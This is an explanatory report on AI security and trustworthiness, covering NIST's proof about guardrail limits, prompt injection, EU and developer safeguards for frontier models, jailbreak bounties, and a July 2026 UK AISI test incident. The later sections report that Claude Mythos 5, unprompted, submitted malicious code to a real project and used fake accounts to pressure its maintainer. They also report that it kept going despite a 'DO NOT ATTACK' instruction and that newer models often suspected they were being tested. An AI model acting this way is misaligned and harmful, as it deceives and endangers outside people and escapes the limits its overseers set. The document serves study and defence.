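In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, who led NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks. It extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers an organisation whose policy forbids certain prompts, mostly jailbreaks in his examples. He models the guardrails that enforce the policy as a "checker", a procedure that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. He first assumes an ideal system that takes prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Such a system can receive infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting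 a harmless sentence in front of it.

The proof considers the length of the programs that could produce a given prompt:

1. Choose a number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each produces at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, some of them can come only from longer programs.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this for a particular prompt x, by confirming that every program that produces x is longer than n bits.
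3. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that prompt.
4. This search program has a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long.
5. A program far shorter than n bits has now produced x, which contradicts what the checker verified. So the checker can never verify such a statement, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

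Vassilev then adapts the argument to real models, which accept only a limited amount of text. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, but still too large for anyone to test them all. He assumes that an organisation has far fewer guardrails than there are possible attacks.

NIST's conclusion goes further than these steps do. The checker can't verify a particular fact about the length of programs, but a guardrail doesn't need to know anything about program length to block a prompt. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, although nobody would want to use the system. The proof therefore doesn't identify a harmful prompt that must get past a given filter. Vassilev's other argument, that language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to recognise every harmful request, supports the practical conclusion better, as do the many filters that researchers have already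 beaten.

The proof also provides no method for finding a prompt that works, and NIST bases its practical advice on this. Even if some attack always remains, defenders can keep making it harder to find, whereas a company that tests its system once before release and then leaves it alone gives attackers unlimited time to search. Vassilev therefore recommends that organisations employ red teams (testers who act as attackers), update their guardrails whenever the testers find something, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly from attacks that succeed. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

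This advice is good even without the theorem, and the history of Copilot supports it. It also favours measures like CaMeL and least privilege, which limit the harm when a prompt gets past every filter.

### Whether a more trustworthy model is more secure

An assistant that follows its user's intent should ignore a stranger who tells it to do something else. The purchasing manager never wanted her supplier to see the bids, so an assistant that leaks them fails her as well as breaching security. On this view, prompt injection is partly a reliability problem, and better training should improve both reliability and security.

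GPT-6 Astra provides some evidence for this. It resisted more injections than GPT-5.6 Sol and, in simulated office work, caused fewer unwanted outcomes such as disclosing data or buying something without permission. When neither model had instructions on when to ask for confirmation, the rate of these outcomes was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. In another test, OpenAI gave each model a browsing task and access to a message board that encouraged improper acts, such as revealing private information. Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did.

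Understanding intent matters most when the user wants the assistant to act on outside text. If the manager asks it to deal with her suppliers' requests, it should move a delivery date for one supplier but refuse to forward the bids to another. Ignoring every instruction in an email would make the assistant secure but useless for this job, and obeying them all would make it dangerous, so it has to judge what she would approve. Developers try to improve this kind of judgement when they make a model more trustworthy.

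But the two qualities don't always improve together. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection test but was only roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in the alignment assessment. A model can learn to disregard commands in emails and still mislead its user about its own work, and a model that sincerely tries to help may believe a forged message that appears to come from the manager's boss.

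A trustworthy model also doesn't stop attacks that bypass it. An intruder with the manager's password can open the bids himself, and even a faithful assistant would help him find them, because it can't distinguish him from the manager.

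## Safety and security measures for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A malicious user might get one to help develop a weapon, and a thief might copy its weights without sending it a prompt. EU rules and developers' policies list separate measures for these two problems, usually under "safety" or "deployment" for harmful use and under "security" for theft. "Safety" is narrower here than trustworthiness because it mostly concerns catastrophes, rather than harms such as unfair loan refusals.

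### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier whose failures or misuse could harm society as a whole. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

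Developers who sign the chapter must examine four dangers in every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and humans losing control of the model. They also consider other risks, including those to privacy and non-discrimination, but only where the harm could spread widely. Developers may release a model only after judging its risks acceptable by criteria they have written and justified. If the risks are too high, they must add safety or security measures and repeat the assessment.

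The table sorts the Code's main examples by place.

| | Safety mitigations | Security mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Users misuse the model, or the model itself behaves dangerously | Somebody steals, leaks or gains unauthorised access to the model |
| In the model | Clean the training data, and train the model to refuse certain requests | Check the training data for signs of tampering |
| Around the model | Filter inputs and outputs, and admit vetted users first | Run the model in a sealed-off environment so that it can't copy itself out |
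| Infrastructure | Give AI agents identifiers and their own communication protocols | Encrypt the weights, keep a register of every copy and restrict entry to data centres |
| Governance | Separate commitments on responsibility and reporting | The same commitments, plus background checks on staff and outside security reviews |

Developers decide which attackers their security must withstand, but the Code sets a minimum. They have to plan for a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who start with good attack infrastructure but no access to the company. They also have to plan for insiders, a term that covers disgruntled employees, spies who have taken jobs at the company, and models that try to copy their own weights. The term also covers accidental leaks, which would not be a security matter under the intent test,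 even though they make the weights as public as deliberate leaks do.

The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Unlike the safety commitment, it also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

### The legal duties in Article 55

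The chapter is one way to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties:

- evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

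The Code's safety mitigations mainly serve the second duty in Article 55, and its security mitigations mainly serve the fourth. Article 15 covers high-risk systems and so applies only to certain uses of AI, while the duties in Article 55 apply to the model whether the provider sells it alone or builds it into a product, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. Signing the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

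The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The theft of a model's weights counts as a breach, so it has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because a thief can start using the model at once. The deadlines depend on the damage, so a developer doesn't have to classify the cause before reporting.

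### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic introduced a similar pair of measures when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft, which together make up ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established this. It also wanted practice with the measures before they became necessary.

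Anthropic's deployment measures concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many dangerous questions. Anthropic chose this focus because experts told it that making a weapon of mass destruction takes a long time, requires many skills and often fails, so a beginner would need a model's help repeatedly. It accepts that a user may sometimes extract a single fact that is easy to find elsewhere.

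Separate language models, called classifiers, scan Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring looks for anything they miss. When staff learn of a new jailbreak, they can generate similar examples and retrain the classifiers on them, a process Anthropic expected to take days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research.

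Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary approval from a second person. Company devices run only approved software. Most of these controls are good conventional cybersecurity that a bank might also use.

The Security Standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, because Anthropic expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to those programmes' ability to do harm. It also excludes employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic widened that exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it introduced the safeguards. The reason for excluding states doesn't apply to insiders, because an employee who doesn't want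 weapons could sell the weights to a group that does. Two-party approval makes this harder, but the EU's Code is stricter as written, since it counts senior managers and researchers among the insiders a developer must plan for.

### Why stolen weights escape the filters

A classifier can block only the requests that pass through it. Anthropic's classifiers run alongside the model on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. A thief who copied the weights could run the model on other computers, where neither Anthropic nor its partners could filter prompts, monitor use or cut off access. Anthropic says stolen weights could give people access to its models "without deployment protections".

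If someone steals a model's weights, its refusals survive at first because training builds them into the weights. But the thief can fine-tune the model to remove them, which Anthropic thinks would probably be easy. When a user finds a jailbreak, the developer can update the classifiers for every customer, but it can't update the stolen copy.

| Measure | Place | Effect on a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
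| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | In the model | Still helps, until the thief trains the model on that material |
| Train the model to refuse | In the model | Helps until the thief removes the refusals |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Around the model | None |
| Vetting users and closing accounts | Around the model and governance | None |
| Two-party approval and limits on outgoing data | Infrastructure | None, though they still protect the next model |

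The deployment measures therefore depend on the security measures. The security measures depend much less on the deployment measures, because a jailbreak usually gives a user forbidden answers but not the weights. A developer that publishes its weights voluntarily gives up the filters, so the Code lists initially withholding the weights as a safety mitigation, even though it sounds like a security measure.

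Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. Because the weights are so large, this makes them slow to steal. For example, a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. The security team would have that long to notice the traffic. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time to less than five days, probably with some loss of quality. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

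### Current developer policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer with such models have a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights.

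Anthropic recommends stronger measures for more dangerous models. For models that could replace the scarce experts a group would need to develop new weapons of this kind, it recommends safeguards that even well-funded groups are unlikely to defeat. It thinks this would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends controls on all insiders, including the chief executive, which would cover the employees whom ASL-3 left out.

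Anthropic commits to less than it recommends for the industry. For the new-weapons level, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. It says it can't commit to the full recommendations alone, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of its commitments apply if it can be confident that its competitors are following the recommendations too. The problem is real, but every developer can give the same reason for waiting, which leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for judging any of them.

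OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 around three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" in one of them needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI divides the safeguards into measures against malicious users, measures against a misaligned model, and security controls that protect the weights. Singhal notes that OpenAI puts a model's ability and tendency to undermine its safeguards in a research category, so this danger doesn't have the same fixed levels. Like Anthropic, OpenAI takes competition into account. It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

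### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used the same arrangement in June, which The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* described as two products with a shared base model and different guardrails. Less than three months before the June release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model and let only a handful of organisations use it.

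When Fable's safeguards flag a query, a less capable model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Claude Opus 5. Unlike a refusal, this still gives some help to an honest user whose question looks suspicious. A malicious user who persuades the weaker model to answer gets only what that model can offer.

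The other main safeguard is checking who the customer is. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access through verification programmes. Verification is a governance measure, and it relies on ordinary account security, since an intruder with a verified researcher's password would get that researcher's access.

These safeguards seem to have little effect on most users. On a benchmark of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos scored 75.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. The safeguards mostly hinder people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as a hospital security team probing its own network. Anthropic has revised the biology safeguards on Fable 5 to flag fewer harmless queries.

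Anthropic also keeps data from Fable users for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Stored conversations can reveal misuse that no single message would show, but storing them also gives an intruder more to steal and may break a customer's privacy rules. Anthropic is preparing a system for business customers that automatically monitors prompts and answers in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is available, eligible customers can use Fable without the 30-day retention.

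Routing, verification and monitoring all happen outside the model, so Anthropic can tighten or relax them for one customer without retraining. They restrict access to the model's dangerous abilities but don't remove those abilities from the weights, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would get the abilities that Mythos customers must apply to use. Anthropic could try to remove them by training the model differently, but it would then have nothing special to offer the vetted researchers, and the model couldn't help anyone find and fix security flaws.

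### Who should handle reports of jailbreaks

Jailbreaks, like theft, involve an adversary, but the harm usually falls on people outside the company. Instructions injected by a third party are easier to classify as a security problem because they make an assistant act against its user.

EU texts place jailbreaks under both safety and security. The Code requires safety mitigations to resist jailbreaking, while Recital 115 of the AI Act lists "circumvention of safety measures" alongside model theft among the matters that cybersecurity protection should consider. The choice matters in practice because the Code exempts models weaker than a freely downloadable one from its security commitment. Since the Code places jailbreak resistance under safety instead, developers of exempt models cannot ignore it.

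Companies face a similar choice when an outsider reports a jailbreak. Many run bug bounties, which pay researchers for finding security flaws, but these programs often exclude jailbreaks.

In October 2025, Google opened a bounty for its AI products that excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's content. It asked people to report these through the product itself, because those reports include details that safety teams need, such as the model version. Google also argued that fixing content problems means studying trends across many reports and retraining models over a long period, which doesn't fit a programme meant to reward individual researchers promptly. The bounty does pay for attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data.

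Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers prompt-based attacks only if they affect the security of someone other than the attacker. If a user gets Copilot to write something offensive that only the user sees, the report belongs in Microsoft's feedback channels. This keeps the security team focused on cases like EchoLeak, where an outsider could read a victim's files.

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its general security bounty because it did not consider them individual bugs that engineers can fix one by one. In 2025, however, it opened a separate biology bounty, offering $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated its safeguards on a fixed set of questions. Anthropic also pays for universal jailbreaks that get past its ASL-3 classifiers.

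One objection to leaving jailbreaks out of bug bounties is that researchers who expect no reward may publish or sell what they find, which Anthropic gives as a reason for its own bounty. Another objection is that researchers who use a feedback form may get no reply and no date for a fix, whereas security teams have long experience providing both. The Code helps some researchers, because developers who sign it must give selected outside evaluators free access to their models and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

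Microsoft's rule suits a company that is protecting its customers from one another, but it doesn't account for harm to the public. A prompt that reliably produced help with weapons would not affect the security of any other Copilot user, yet it could endanger far more people than a leaked mailbox would.

The companies are right that a bounty for every bad answer would be unworkable, because somebody can nearly always get a model to write something rude, and thousands of such reports would bury the serious ones. This justifies sorting reports by severity, but not sending all jailbreaks to a feedback form. A universal jailbreak for a dangerous capability should get the same treatment as a serious software flaw, with a named contact, a severity rating and a deadline, even if the safety team does the repair. The separate bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic come close to this for biological weapons,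 but in 2025 neither would have covered an equally reliable jailbreak for large-scale fraud.

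## AI agents that take harmful actions unprompted

In July 2026 an AI agent attacked a real software project, although nobody had told it to and no outsider had tampered with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused.

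### The July 2026 test

UK AISI tested seven models on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a piece of data. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

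The most serious case was the attempted supply-chain attack on the software project. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker alters software that other people install. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* that a server in the simulated network sometimes connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model planned for that server to download the altered software.

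The test conditions were permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they could reach GitHub without breaking out of the test environment. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access), because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions.

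AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

### Replays of the attack

AISI's researchers later replayed the attack to find out why the model had carried on. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before the model submitted its code, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

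The researchers added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although some of these runs may have stopped short of an attempt because the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Yet when they asked the model about the attack directly, it answered more often than not that going ahead was out of scope and would harm a real person once about four statements were in place.

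Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the number to three runs in 25. That is a large improvement, but three is still a lot for such a clear instruction. An operator would normally put this rule in the agent's original instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". The model kept giving reasons to treat the maintainer as part of the exercise, such as the mention of AI coding tools in the maintainer's profile, even though many real programmers use them. The team catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They think training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allows them to finish a task, but they had no details of the training and call their evidence indirect.

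Deutscher quotes Anthropic's hypothesis of "momentum", in which the model's notes and earlier actions imply that someone has already approved what it is doing. The replays are evidence against part of this hypothesis, because the model still attacked after the researchers had removed misleading words such as "persona" from the notes. But the notes still recorded what the model had already done, so momentum may be part of the explanation.

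The remedy for unprompted harmful actions depends on their cause. If an agent's own notes lead it to act harmfully, the operator can have a person or a second model review those notes at intervals, which is a safeguard outside the model. If training produced the behavior, the developer has to correct it in the model itself.

### How AISI and Anthropic classified it

AISI declared a security incident on the day it found the attack. In October it examined the same events as an alignment failure. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) includes respecting the limits people have set as part of alignment. AISI also accepted that its own design choices had partly made the behaviour possible.

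Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It had been milder about three other cases it disclosed on 30 July, which Forkast reports it described as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that in those cases, Claude models got into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in another company's test environment put them online.

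The difference has some basis because, Anthropic notes, the testers in the earlier cases had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which gave it better reason to think its targets weren't real. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's later analysis of those cases also found that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating targets as simulated. The same incident can therefore involve faults in both the test environment and the model.

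### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

In their October advice on training and testing agents, NIST, NSA and CISA call this kind of event a "control incident". In such an incident, an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed to define the task or to maintain human oversight. The policies can be explicit or implicit, so the July test could qualify even though AISI had never written down a rule against deceiving strangers. An event can qualify during development, testing or ordinary use, whether or not it affects anyone outside the organisation.

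The agencies compare a control incident with the established US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which is an event that, without lawful authority, damages or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. An event also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

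One definition concerns the source and the other the target, so a single event can meet both. This avoids a problem with the direction test, which gave different results for the agent and for the server it broke into. The draft European standard, which refers to "malicious third parties", has no such pair of terms.

"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, or somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor in the model, the agencies count the resulting action as instructed, even though the operator didn't ask for it, and don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Like the intent test, this exclusion separates two problems that need different investigations. After a prompt injection, the security team has to find out how the attacker got in and who else received the message, whereas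 a control incident involves no attacker, so the team has to examine the agent and the limits it crossed.

Some cases are still hard to classify. If a malicious email tells an assistant to forward a file, and the assistant forwards it and then deletes the original unasked, the attacker directed only the first action. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The definition leaves unclear whether another agent can be an "adversarial source", and therefore whether those later agents acted on instructions.

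### Four examples

The first example in the table comes from Anthropic's July cases, as Forkast reports them. The other three are invented and involve the building firm's assistant, which can now place orders.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems download it | Yes: nobody directed it to attack outsiders | Yes: the package threatens the integrity of those systems |
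| The assistant, asked only to compare steel prices, orders €40,000 of steel | Yes: it goes beyond its task | No: no information or computer system is at risk |
| A supplier hides instructions in an email, and the assistant sends him his rivals' bids | No: an attacker directed it | Yes: the bids lose their confidentiality |
| The assistant, told to order 60 windows, misreads a drawing and orders the wrong size | No: it stays within its task | No: nobody gains access to anything or alters it |

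Of these cases, the steel order is the least certain to classify. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among the control incidents that can occur outside cybersecurity, but their definition of cybersecurity also covers violations of security policies. If the firm had written its spending limit into its security policy, the order could count as both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

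The wrong windows might cost the firm as much as the unwanted steel, but neither definition covers them. Neither covers the police face search either, because its false matches involved no attacker and no agent exceeding its limits. An organisation that tracked only these two kinds of incident would miss most ordinary failures of accuracy and fairness.

AISI's test was clearly a control incident. It was probably a cybersecurity incident too, even though the maintainer blocked the code, because the US definition includes imminent threats to a system's integrity. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service.

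### Cybersecurity practice for a failure of trustworthiness

When an agent exceeds its operator's limits without an attacker causing it, that is a trustworthiness failure. The agencies still recommend mostly cybersecurity practices, and they label many of their recommendations with codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the general security guide that the Cyber AI Profile is based on. The table lists some of these recommendations.

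| What the agencies recommend | Framework code and function | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access to what its task requires | PR.AA-05, Protect | Around the model and infrastructure |
| Restrict network access, where possible to a list of approved destinations | PR.IR-01, Protect | Infrastructure |
| Build ways to block or stop an agent quickly | RS.MI-01, Respond | Around the model and infrastructure |
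| Test the controls with people and AI systems before relying on them | ID.IM-02, Identify | Governance |
| Set criteria and severity scores for incidents | ID.RA-06, Identify, and RS.MA-03, Respond | Governance |
| Tell the agent clearly what its task includes and excludes | None | Around the model |

None of these measures changes the model's weights. Only the last depends on the agent's cooperation, and it is also the only one in the table without a code. Elsewhere the agencies advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, which is how a security team would plan for an intruder.

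This is a sensible way to plan because the measures work even if no one knows why an agent misbehaves. A network rule that blocked posting to GitHub would have stopped the malicious submission, whatever the model had concluded about the maintainer. The rule could still have allowed downloads, which were the reason the agent had internet access. Clear instructions would also have helped, but the agent ignored even "DO NOT ATTACK" in three of 25 replays.

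The approach also suits organisations that can't retrain the model. UK AISI could not change Mythos 5, so it adjusted the environment in which it tested the model. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of its work around the beginning of October.

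Cybersecurity measures are less effective when the harmful action uses access that the agent legitimately needs. The building firm's assistant has to be able to order steel, and a network rule that allows the orders the manager wants will also allow ones she doesn't. The firm could require her approval for orders above a certain sum, but for smaller orders it would rely on the assistant's judgement, which depends mostly on training.

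### What remains for training and release decisions

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%. Of Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never tried.

Better training may explain that improvement, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret.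 In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if those obstacles were smaller. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

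Developers have to use evidence like this to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, after the incidents, and raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though UK AISI had found in pre-release tests that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Both sets of tests ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

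A developer can also decide not to release a model, which is a governance measure. AISI can put an agent on a closely watched network, but a developer has little control over how thousands of customers set up their agents. If a model tends to exceed its task, withholding it protects the customers with the weakest controls and everyone their agents might reach, which the agencies' practices can't do. Withholding the model doesn't correct it, and staff can still run it inside the company. The agencies' advice matters most there, because they wrote it mainly for organisations that train and test agents.

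Even when outsiders such as AISI run some of the tests, the developer judges the results by its own standards. Singhal criticises this arrangement in developers' safety frameworks. The agencies recommend partnering with independent auditors and evaluators, but the advice is voluntary.

### People outside the organisation

In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the agencies' advice leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

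One of the agencies' ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and they also advise organisations to set up channels for third-party reports. But a channel is useful only to someone who knows which organisation runs the agent. The maintainer in July was dealing with what looked like several strangers on GitHub and had no reason to contact a government institute. AISI had to tell GitHub about the attack itself, and together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with.

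Severity scores could also understate harm to people. The agencies suggest considering what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. The July attack was minor by the second measure because the code never got in, even though someone had to fend off sustained deception by an agent that didn't tire. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so they could still add a measure of the effect on people.

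AISI concedes that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance. It advises other organisations to maintain ordinary security and be careful with outside code. This is good advice, but it leaves the maintainers of small projects, many of them volunteers, to guard against failures that the developer and the tester were much better placed to prevent.
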